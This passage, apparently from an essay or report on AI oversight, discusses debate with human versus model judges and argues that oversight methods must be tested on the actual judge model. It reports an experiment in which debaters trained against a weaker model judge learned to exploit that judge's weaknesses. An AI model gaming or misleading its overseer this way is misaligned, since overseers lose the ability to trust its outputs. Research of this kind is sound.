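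The objection also weakens arguments for automated oversight that rely on human experiments. The debates Carro and colleagues used helped human judges but had no consistent effect on model judges, so a company can't assume that debate will work with a model as judge because it worked with people. It has to test the model it will use, and test again when it changes models. Training can also change the result, because the assistant may learn what misleads its judge. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment in which training with a weaker model as judge improved debaters' accuracy in mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

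Studies of reliance and persuasion still need human participants, no matter who does the overseeing, because the users who rely on an assistant or change their minds after talking to it are human. People also have to decide what counts as a good answer when there is no answer key.

Model overseers may also pass doubtful cases to people. Those cases will usually be harder than average, so a company can't assume that people will judge them as accurately as ordinary ones. It would need to test people on the cases its model passes on.
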